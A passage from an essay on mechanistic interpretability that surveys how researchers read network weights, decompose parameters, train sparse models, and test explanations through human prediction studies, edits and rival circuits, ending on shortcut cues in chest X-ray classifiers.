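No one has a complete list of features for a network of this size. Researchers have studied InceptionV1 for years, but *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still lists understanding the whole network as remaining work. But suppose someone had a complete list for the digit network that correctly named everything its 16 second-stage channels detect.

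Suppose we copy that network and swap the final-layer weights behind the scores for 3 and 8. Both networks have the same filters and, up to the final layer, the same activations on every image, so they have the same list of features. The original classifies 3s correctly, but the copy classifies them as 8s because its final layer combines the features differently.

*Learned Features* describes a similar case with dogs. Suppose a network has units for snouts, fluffy fur and snow, and another unit for huskies. If the husky unit relies on snow, the network may mistake a wolf in the snow for a husky, or miss a husky on a lawn. A list of these units shows that the network can detect snow, but not whether the husky unit uses it.

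A list of features also doesn't explain how the network detects them. We can know that a unit responds to curves, for example, without knowing how a few layers of multiplication and addition find curves of any colour and many sizes. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) looked for the explanation in the network's weights.

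## Reading the weights

A record of every step in a neural network's calculation, from input to output, is a complete explanation of its answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the straightforward explanation. For the digit network and one scrawled 7, it would list every multiplication and addition behind the ten scores. They note that such a record is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, but they don't consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

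A full record of a network's computation is perfectly faithful in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because it matches the network's activations at every layer and not just its final answer. But they also want an explanation to be short enough to grasp and general enough to predict outputs that nobody has computed yet. Shortness alone isn't enough, since compressing the weights into a zip file makes them shorter but no easier to understand.

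### Weights that need names

A first-stage filter shows what a better explanation looks like. The edge detector whose rows are each −1, 0, 1 gives 3 on a vertical edge and 0 on a uniform patch, but those are only two results from a record. From the nine weights we can work out the result for every patch:

output = (sum of the right column) − (sum of the left column)

Brightening all nine pixels equally therefore does not change the output, and a horizontal edge gives 0. A diagonal edge with the rows 0 1 1, 0 0 1 and 0 0 0 gives 2. If pixels lie between 0 and 1, the output cannot exceed 3. One line describes the output for all of the more than 10²¹ possible patches.

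This doesn't work in the next layer. Suppose a second-stage filter has three weights of 1 in a column, all applied to the same first-stage channel, and zeros everywhere else. These weights would respond to a bright vertical bar if they were applied to pixels. If the channel detects vertical edges, the filter responds to a vertical edge about eight pixels long. If the channel detects horizontal edges, the filter responds to several horizontal edges, one above another. The weights are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell what the filter responds to until we know what the channel detects.

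Researchers often publish pictures of first-layer weights but rarely of any others, because first-layer weights, as *Visualizing Weights* points out, connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the image, so people can look at them as small images. For the other layers, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes two steps, neither of them easy. Researchers must first understand the units correctly, then understand the weights that connect them.

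Polysemantic units make the second step much harder. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020, *Zoom In*). One can first split the units into features, as Gorton did with a double-curve unit, and then work out the weights between the features, but any mistake in the split carries over into the reading of the weights.

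### The curve circuit

InceptionV1's curve detectors were a good place to try reading the weights, because researchers had also identified many of the units that feed them. These units are mostly line detectors and "early curve" detectors, which respond to smaller, less perfect curves.

InceptionV1 computes these curve detectors with two convolutions in a row, one that compresses the channels and one with 5 by 5 filters. Olah and colleagues first multiplied the two together to make the weights readable. This gives a single 5 by 5 grid of weights from each earlier channel to each curve detector. The grids are an approximation because the multiplication ignores a ReLU between the two convolutions. The earlier layer has 256 channels, so each curve detector has 25 × 256 = 6,400 combined weights.

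The grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a full curve detector of the same orientation has strong positive weights along a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. The full detector therefore responds to short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. The grid from the early detector of the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same curve. If the two orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the curve where they align better.

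Negative weights reduce a curve detector's response to straight lines and to arcs that bend the other way. Suppose a simplified detector's curve passes through five positions, and each position has a weight of 1 from the matching early detector and −1 from the opposite one. An arc that fully activates the matching detector at all five positions scores 5, and a fragment that covers two positions scores 2. An arc that bends the other way gets a negative score, which ReLU turns into 0. If a straight line half-activates both early detectors wherever it passes, their contributions cancel. In the real network they cancel less exactly, because line detectors also feed the curve detectors.

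The pattern repeats. A curve detector turned by some angle has nearly the same grids, turned by the same angle. If a is an earlier unit, b a later one, and T replaces each unit with its rotated counterpart, then

W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b))

Someone who understands one curve detector therefore understands most of how the other nine work. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show four curve detectors and state that they picked them for their clean weights and even spacing, so the published picture is tidier than the network as a whole.

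The same kind of description works for earlier layers. Simple edge filters combine to form detectors for short, rough lines, which combine to form detectors for lines and early curves, which in turn combine to form curve detectors. At each step, the positive weights lie along the shape that the later unit detects.

### Writing the weights by hand

If this account is right, someone should be able to build curve detectors from it without copying the trained weights. Cammarata and colleagues tried this with a small Python program, which according to Olah filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. They then showed drawn curves to both the artificial and the natural detectors, and the artificial ones responded approximately as the natural ones did over a range of radii and orientations.

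The artificial detectors were worse than the natural ones at ignoring colour and texture, so the description left out part of what the trained weights do. The comparison also used drawings, so it doesn't establish how well the artificial detectors would replace the natural ones on photographs.

Lillicrap and Kording asked for a language compact enough that someone could write a network in it without training one. Cammarata and colleagues came close to providing such a language for the curve detectors. They used only a few ideas (lines, curves, tangents and rotation) to write a working version of the circuit, which has about 50,000 weights. This is good evidence that trained weights are sometimes regular enough to summarise.

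But curves may be an unusually easy case, because one description covers ten orientations. Rotated copies become less common in the middle layers of InceptionV1, where mirror-image pairs are more typical. Olah and colleagues traced one such pair through four layers. One pathway detects dogs' heads facing left and the other detects heads facing right. Each inhibits the other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. This symmetry only halves the work of describing the weights, and those that distinguish a dog's snout from other shapes still have to be described separately. A network that distinguishes more than a hundred kinds of dog also has to contain many of the arbitrary facts that Lillicrap and Kording thought would prevent a short description.

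Sometimes the features in a circuit don't correspond to individual units. Olah and colleagues found a unit in layer mixed4c that detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The weights to the next layer spread this car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, rather than passing it to another car unit. Describing that step unit by unit would make a simple operation confusing.

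### Splitting the weights into components

Another approach is to divide the weights themselves into parts without first deciding what each unit means. The standard tool for dividing a table of numbers is the singular value decomposition, and Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, applied it to convolutional networks. They write each filter as one row of a table. The digit network's second stage would become a table of 16 rows and 72 columns, which the method rewrites as a sum of at most 16 parts:

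W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how strongly its input contains one pattern, v, and adds one combination of output channels, u, in proportion. The number σ is the part's strength. Praggastis and colleagues treat the strongest parts as the features most important to the network.

One could also write out every filter at every position, which for this stage would take a table of 1,936 rows and 1,352 columns. Praggastis and colleagues prefer the small table because it reflects how the filters share their weights across positions.

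The trouble is that the decomposition depends only on the weights and not on how the network uses them. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs and simply copies its input, so its table of weights is

W = [1 0; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. We can split this table into one part that copies the first number and another that copies the second. But we can also split it into ½(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ and ½(1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ, which add up to the same table. All the strengths are equal to 1, so the singular value decomposition gives no reason to prefer either split.

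We can choose between the splits by looking at the inputs the layer receives. If it only receives (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first split needs one part for each input, while the second needs both parts. If it only receives (1, 1) and (1, −1), the reverse is true.

Parameter decomposition makes this idea into a method. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each table of weights as

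W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

and allow more components than the table has rows or columns, because a network may have more mechanisms than units. The components, together with a term for whatever is left over, must add up to the original weights. As few as possible should matter on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Finally, it should be safe to remove the components that don't matter on an input, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.

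The condition "in any combination" matters because a decomposition could contain a component and its exact negative. Removing both would change nothing, so both might seem unnecessary, but removing only one would change the output. Testing a few random combinations could miss this, so Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combination whose removal changes the output most, and train the components to keep that change small.

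Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, trace the method to a 2025 version that required a great deal of computation because each component could be as large as the whole network. A second version, also from 2025, used the smaller components in the formula above and removed them at random. The version by Bushnaq and colleagues added the search for damaging combinations and was the first to decompose a full language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million weights.

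It produced 9,972 components. In the attention layers, components often spanned several units that researchers usually study one at a time. Two components together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues also changed the model's predictions about emotions by editing its weights by hand.

Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the weights that matter for chosen inputs, which takes much less computation. They applied this to a 12-layer model that completes the Python phrases "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" with the usual "np" and "pd", and found 248 components. They took two pairs of components that seemed specific to the two phrases and swapped what each component in a pair writes, with some rescaling. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is impressive because the training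 hadn't optimised the components for such a swap and these were the only two pairs they tried. But the result concerns two short memorised phrases, and they expect broader knowledge to be harder to edit.

All these results come from transformers, but Bushnaq and colleagues say the method can readily be applied to any architecture. The table that Praggastis and colleagues use would be a natural way to apply it to filters. This would mean deciding separately at each position in the image which components matter, since a filter might need one component on the loop of a 9 and another on its stem. Chrisman and colleagues tried a related method on a convolutional network as well as a transformer in 2025, but none of the parameter decomposition figures given here come from a convolutional network.

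### Many decompositions of the same weights

The copying layer has two decompositions that add up to its weights, and larger tables have far more. Critics can therefore ask why any one of them should count as the network's own mechanisms. Requiring that few components matter on each input narrows the choice, but perhaps not to a single decomposition. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model with different seeds, the best-matching components had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction.

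That figure doesn't prove the decompositions contradict each other. If a mechanism needs two components, it can be divided between them in many equally good ways, just as two autoencoders can divide the same set of curves at different places. Vigouroux and Sharkey found much better agreement between seeds on the numpy and pandas phrases. They also decomposed the model for each phrase separately and for both together, and 69 of the 77 components from the joint run had a strong match in at least one of the separate runs. So a decomposition may be fairly stable for a narrow question even when it isn't for the whole network.

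Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, agree that weights alone don't determine the decomposition, and they use the activations to narrow it down. Their method finds features in the activations, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and pairs each feature with one component of the weights. The component is on only when its feature is active:

ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

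Here x is the layer's input, g_c is 1 if feature c is active and 0 otherwise, and ŷ should come close to the layer's real output. Training simultaneously reduces the error in ŷ and the error in reconstructing the activations from the features.

Cao and colleagues tested this on one table of weights from each of three language models, the largest with eight billion weights. To find out whether components had a recognisable meaning, they asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five pieces of text, four that activated one component and one that activated another. For components from Gemma-2-2B, it was right 62% of the time with their method and 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. The components Cao and colleagues found also overlapped much less in the text that activated them (0.03 against 0.44, on a scale where 1 means complete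 overlap).

These are clear improvements in readability, but to get them Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that components add up to the original weights and withstand removal in any combination. Both requirements had mixed or negative effects when they tried them. Without them, the components approximate what the layer does on typical inputs, and there is less reason to trust them on off-distribution inputs. A different set of features would also lead to different components, and it is uncertain which features are real. I would want the two requirements back before using such a decomposition to explain what the network does with an unusual cheque.

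### Training with most weights at zero

A network with few connections would be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The digit network would have five weights left at that rate, so the method needs much wider layers to make up for the missing connections.

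They then measured how much of a model is needed for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each of 20 tasks, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the error on the task below a set level, fixing each removed unit at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well overall.

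The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One early neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the place where the quotation has to close. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine it uses, so a person can check them all. By comparison, a curve detector in InceptionV1 has 6,400 combined weights on its input side alone.

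Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They also found that sparser models of the same size predict code less well, and that models are hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These models too are transformers. Engineers have long removed weights from convolutional networks to save computation, but that doesn't necessarily make the networks readable.

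The more basic objection is that a sparse network is a different network. If a bank wants to know why its present cheque reader misread a 7, training and studying a sparse one won't answer the question. Replacing the cheque reader with the sparse one is a good solution if the sparse one is accurate enough, but it won't explain the old reader's mistakes.

Gao and colleagues partly address this by training a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other at every layer. The training aims to keep the two interchangeable, so that switching from one to the other partway through a calculation gives nearly the same output. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and the translation is an approximation that could hide differences between the models.

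One circuit in a sparse model also revealed a weakness in ordinary models. The sparse model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The sparse model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Studying a sparse network can therefore suggest what to look for in an ordinary one, though one shared failure doesn't prove that both work in the same way.

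### The weights nobody has read

Even in InceptionV1, researchers have not interpreted most of the weights. In 2020, Olah estimated that researchers understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and wrote that no one completely understood any non-trivial network. The curve circuit has 50,000 weights, less than 1% of the network's roughly seven million.

The curve circuit also contains many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues say they don't understand. Small weights can matter if there are enough of them. In the simplified curve detector, a full arc scores 5. Six thousand further weights of 0.001 would add 6 if all their inputs had an activation of 1. If the weights had mixed signs, their contributions would mostly cancel, but we can't establish that they do by reading only the large weights.

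Olah and colleagues reply that they saw no sign in the weights of a second cause that would activate the curve detectors, and that any other cause must be rare or weak. This is reasonable for curve detectors. They also argue that claims about small circuits are precise enough to be proved wrong, and that with enough effort people could use them to explain the whole network. Whether that is feasible depends on how much effort it would take, since they write of thousands of hours spent on individual neurons in a network that is small by current standards.

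Language models might be able to do the work of reading weights. Takehi and colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could tell from a small network's weights which game it had learned to play. GPT-6 Astra also raised another model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested the claim about reading weights, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and convolutional networks.

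Ahmed trained networks of about 125,000 weights on five collections of images. Each test gave the language model a network's layout and every weight, rounded to three decimal places, as text, but not the names of the collection or its classes. The model had no tools and couldn't run the network. In most tests it had to name the collection, but for the satellite images it had to describe what the images and each output showed.

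| Network trained on | Network's accuracy | Language model's answer | Its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 82.4% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, outputs reordered | 82.4% | CIFAR-10, with the classes in their usual order | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, weights shuffled within each table | 7.8% | CIFAR-10, as a best guess | 45% |
| Japanese characters | 97.8% | MNIST digits | 80% |
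| Cats and dogs | 87.7% | CIFAKE, a different collection | 30% |
| Fast food | 54.7% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Satellite images | 99.6% | Photographs of animals | 70% |

In CIFAR-10's usual order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals, and the final layer's weights separate the two groups. In the second row, which is the most informative, Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. The language model correctly grouped these four together, so it had detected real structure in the weights. But it named the classes as if they were still in the usual order, and all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong.

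It made a similar mistake with the satellite images. It correctly found a feature for dark green that raised the score of output 4, but concluded that output 4 was "frog" when it was "trees".

The model was good at calculations that needed only a few numbers. It worked out that one network had stopped training after three updates from a running average that keeps 90% of its old value at each update. The values in the file were close to 0.9³ = 0.729. But it reported that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle ones. People also find the middle layers harder to read, because the first layer connects to colours and the last to classes, while the layers between them have no ready-made names.

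Ahmed's results show that a correct name is weak evidence of a correct reading when the name is famous. Running the satellite network on a few photographs of forests would have exposed the mistake about frogs. The results don't show that language models can't read weights, because Ahmed ran most of the tests once, on a single language model, and concedes that following 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader. Ahmed also cites a system that simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy, after being trained for the task and allowed to hand some of the calculation to ordinary code.

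## Testing whether an explanation predicts the network's behaviour

Investigators can test any explanation the way they could test the claim that output 4 means "frog", by using it to predict something and then running the network. They can check whether a person who knows the explanation can predict outputs on new inputs, whether an edit based on the explanation has the predicted effect, and whether a rival explanation predicts the results equally well.

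### Predicting outputs on new inputs

An accurate network's answers are easy to predict without any explanation. The Fidle notebook's network read 98.74% of its test digits correctly, so someone who can read digits and knows nothing about the network would predict about 9,874 of its 10,000 answers. To show that an explanation helps, a test has to use the 126 images that the network misread, or compare the predictions of people who saw the explanation with those of people who didn't.

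In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online to predict the answers of networks that choose between two classes, so guessing would score 50%. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five images with the network's answers and then predicted its answers on seven new ones. Some participants also saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, because a map can reveal an answer without explaining it. One control group saw maps of what catches the eye in a picture, computed without the network. In the task with wolves and huskies, the network had got half the examples wrong, so being able to tell the animals apart didn't help.

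The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after the third session for two of the six methods tested. SmoothGrad averages slope maps over several noisy copies of an image.

| Task | No map | Map made without the network | GradCAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9 | 61.4 | 84.1 | 78.0 |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 86.3 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 61.4 |

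Over the three sessions, both methods helped significantly with huskies and wolves, and SmoothGrad also helped with leaves. No method helped with foxes. The husky network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, so a map that highlights the background more or less shows that rule. With foxes, a map may highlight the ears without showing what about them matters. Colin and colleagues think this is why the maps failed, and they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. Their explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three tasks. A map's faithfulness is usually measured by how far the score falls when the highlighted pixels are removed, and they found that this measure did not predict which maps would help people.

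In other experiments, people predict how single units will respond. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants images that activate a channel of InceptionV1 most and least. The participants then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the main experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time after seeing images made by feature visualisation and 92% after seeing ordinary photographs. Feature visualisation therefore helps, but less than looking up the channel's top photographs. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and lay participants.

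### Larger networks and harder images

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task and found no sign that larger networks are easier to interpret. They might have been, because in a network with more units, each unit should have to respond to fewer things. The study compared nine models, from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. With photographs as the explanation, they were right about 80% of the time for every model. No newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, and the most recent designs were slightly harder.

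Even the 80% overstates how well people can predict a unit's response, because the two photographs in each question came from the extremes of the unit's range. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation, which are still strong examples. Accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualisations it fell almost to chance. People had learned what excites a unit most but not how it responds to other images. Bank staff who can pick out the perfect loop for channel 3 may still be unable to predict how the channel responds to an ordinary cheque.

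In practice, the chance level can also be above 50%. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about it. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because the least activating images let them rule out one option. Relative to these baselines, the transformer is easier to interpret, although ResNet-50 had the higher raw score (83% against 80%).

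Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice with two other tasks. Participants saw a feature's top images, then either clicked where they thought it would be active in a new image or described the feature in words. The study used sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers and analysed responses from 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose "foundation models". People felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score, so their confidence is poor evidence that they can predict where a feature will be active.

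Six models are too few to establish the paper's further conclusion that readability is unrelated to how well a model performs. The correlation between click score and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which is not significant with so few models but would be substantial if it held for more.

An automated test has since covered many more. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program that measures how alike two images look to people. It gives the probability of choosing the right photograph as

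p = σ( α(Δ₊ − Δ₋) )

Here Δ₊ is how much more the right photograph resembles the unit's most activating images than its least activating ones, and Δ₋ is the same quantity for the wrong photograph. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to human results. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 questions. For single units, these scores correlated at 0.80 with human scores. Noise in the human data would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to pick units that should be especially easy or hard, and 236 new participants found them easy or hard as predicted.

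They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate models tended to have lower scores (correlation about −0.5). In a ResNet-50 that they trained themselves, the average score was above chance before training began. It peaked at around 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the data, then declined as accuracy rose. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours, and later replaces them with more useful ones that are harder to interpret.

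An explanation passes this first test if people who have it predict the network's behaviour clearly better than people given no explanation or a sham one, both on ordinary inputs and on inputs that the network gets wrong. If they predict no better, the explanation has failed, however convincing people find it.

### Making an edit and predicting its effect

People can pass the first test by relying on a feature that only accompanies the real cause. If the channel whose top images all show a dog with a tennis ball responds to the ball, someone who believes it detects dogs will still predict its responses well. An edit that separates the dog from the ball, such as covering the ball, exposes the mistake.

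Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested people on edits of this kind. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square covered in a different place. Participants chose which copy activated the unit more. The 323 people recruited online were divided among five conditions. Those who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they guessed that covering the main object would matter more. Those who saw feature visualisations were right about 68% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for those who saw other kinds of reference image. Feature visualisations therefore had no clear advantage over the other images. They should have had one if, as their supporters had argued, they isolate what causes a unit to respond,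 while photographs also show things that merely occur alongside the cause.

Researchers can also test an explanation by editing the network itself. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires explanations of vision models to allow controlled experiments and precise interventions.

Suppose the explanation of the digit network is that channel 3 detects loops and the score for 8 depends on it. Switching off channel 3 should then lower the score for 8 on pictures of 8s and barely change the scores on pictures of 1s. It should also lower the score for 8 on pictures of 8s more than switching off another equally active channel does. The edit passes if the right scores change in the right direction and by roughly the right amount, while the others stay the same. If nothing changes, the network may not use the channel, or it may have another way to reach the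 same answer. If accuracy collapses on every digit, the edit has merely broken the network. The exchange of "np" and "pd" in a language model nearly passed this test in full. Writing a circuit by hand, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curves, is a more demanding test because the explanation has to supply every weight.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe an edit to the input that anyone can make. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classifies an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. A heat map would highlight the label but wouldn't explain why it overrides the apple. Researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and, Kästner and Crook add, makes such mistakes easy to predict. The claim about prediction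 is the stronger one, and an explanation found after one failure passes this test only if it predicts another.

An edit can also have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Suppose a network has two units, A and B. A is 2 on images with a loop and 0 on others, but no later layer uses it. B is 0 on every normal image, but the network adds its activation to the score for 8. Loops therefore don't affect the score through either unit. A researcher who believes that the direction (1, 1) carries information about loops takes an image without a loop, where the activations are (0, 0), and copies in the part of (2, 0), the activations for an image with a loop, that lies along (1, 1). This changes the activations to (1, 1). Because B is now 1, the score for 8 rises by 1, and the loop explanation seems to pass the test.

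In 2023, Makelov and others called such cases interpretability illusions. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that, by their definition, even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. The objection concerns which explanations to call illusions, but the example above allows a simpler check. The edit set B to 1, a value it never has on normal images, so it shows what the network would do in a state it doesn't otherwise reach. Researchers should compare edited activations with those that real images produce before counting an edit as a success.

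### Looking for a rival explanation

A network small enough to check by hand shows how two explanations can both do well. Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and it should answer yes if exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(a + b), h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The network's output is ½(h₁ + h₂) + ½(h₃ − 2h₄), and an output above 0.25 means yes. Units h₁ and h₂ compare the inputs, and h₃ and h₄ count them. The table gives the output of the whole network and of each pair with the other switched off.

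| a, b | Whole network | Comparing pair | Counting pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 (no) | 0 (no) | 0 (no) |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 (yes) | 0.5 (yes) | 0.5 (yes) |
| 1, 1 | 0 (no) | 0 (no) | 0 (no) |
| 2, 1 | 0 (no) | 0.5 (yes) | −0.5 (no) |
| 3, 0 | 1 (yes) | 1.5 (yes) | −0.5 (no) |

One researcher could report that the network compares its inputs and another that it counts them, and each could point to a circuit that gives the right answer on all four normal inputs. Switching off either pair changes none of those answers, so this simple edit wouldn't show which explanation is right. The off-distribution inputs in the last two rows do distinguish the explanations, and each explanation incorrectly predicts the whole network's output on at least one of them.

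In 2025, Méloux and others searched exhaustively for such rivals in fully connected networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. They tried two ways of explaining a network. One is to find a part of the network, called a circuit, that reproduces its behaviour, and then work out what that part computes. The other is to start from an algorithm and look for units whose states match its steps. Neither gave a single answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises the findings as several circuits with no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

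The problem seems to extend beyond toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found circuits in large language models that perform a task well but have very little in common. One had only three connections, and the model could do without any one of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is more reassuring. It varied the inputs used to find circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and the resulting circuits had different parts but were functionally interchangeable.

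*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found the opposite. When it varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. The two findings may be compatible, since the other study changed the inputs and not the analysis. If so, the finding about analysis choices matters more to a regulator, because a company could try several defensible methods and submit whichever circuit looks best. A circuit can also depend on the examples used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that a component's measured effect varies a great deal from one input to the next, and that methods for finding circuits inherit this variation.

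One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. An explanation that predicts what the network will do and lets people control the network is no worse because another explanation does the same. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes a similar view, in which researchers can use a sparse autoencoder's features without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. The paper recommends describing the set of explanations that fit the evidence and stating what further evidence would narrow that set.

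Two explanations may also serve different purposes and both be true. An engineer who wants to shrink a cheque reader may need to know which connections it can do without, while a bank worried about smudges needs to know which features the smudges activate. But when two explanations answer the same question differently, as "compares" and "counts" do for the inputs 2, 1, someone who has to know what the network will do can't accept both.

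Stricter criteria might rule out some rival explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes judging explanations by the virtues philosophers look for in scientific theories, and finds that circuit explanations do well on falsifiability and faithfulness but poorly on unifying different phenomena. It makes sense to test the more unifying explanations first, though the correct one may not be the most unifying. Testing on more inputs may not be enough either. The blog post *how far can observation take us* could not distinguish between small circuits by their inputs and outputs alone, even far outside the training distribution. In such cases, researchers have to look at what happens between input and output.

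An explanation passes this test if no serious alternative fits the results equally well but predicts something different about an input that matters to the user. If there is such an alternative, the researcher can still claim whatever the explanations that fit have in common.

### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

Some networks for reading X-rays show why these tests matter. The researchers had the training procedure, the data and the weights, and the networks did well on ordinary test data.

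Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained convolutional networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

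Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the others (1.2%). Sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, and a network could recognise the hospital in more than 99.9% of cases. This showed that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a cue, but not that it did. The lower score in Indiana could have come from differences between the patients.

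Retraining provided the best evidence. Zech and colleagues retrained the network on images selected so that pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one of them. The tenfold difference raised the score on new images from the same hospitals but not on images from Indiana, as expected if the network had learned to use the hospital as a clue. The experiment doesn't show which marks the network used to recognise each hospital. Heat maps highlighted several areas, including the corners of the images, where technicians place metal markers.

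DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a similar problem in networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. According to Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, many of these networks were highly accurate but relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to find possible cues. They also used the edit test, which gives much better evidence than heat maps alone. They altered images, for example by swapping text markers between positive and negative X-rays, and checked how the output changed.

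Grote points out that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well elsewhere. In both cases, testing on images from another hospital was enough to show that something was wrong, but the explanation was needed to find out what was wrong and so what to change in the data.

### A cue that nobody could name

Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists can't do. On X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, and it stayed high on images from other hospitals. The researchers then tried to find out how the networks did it.

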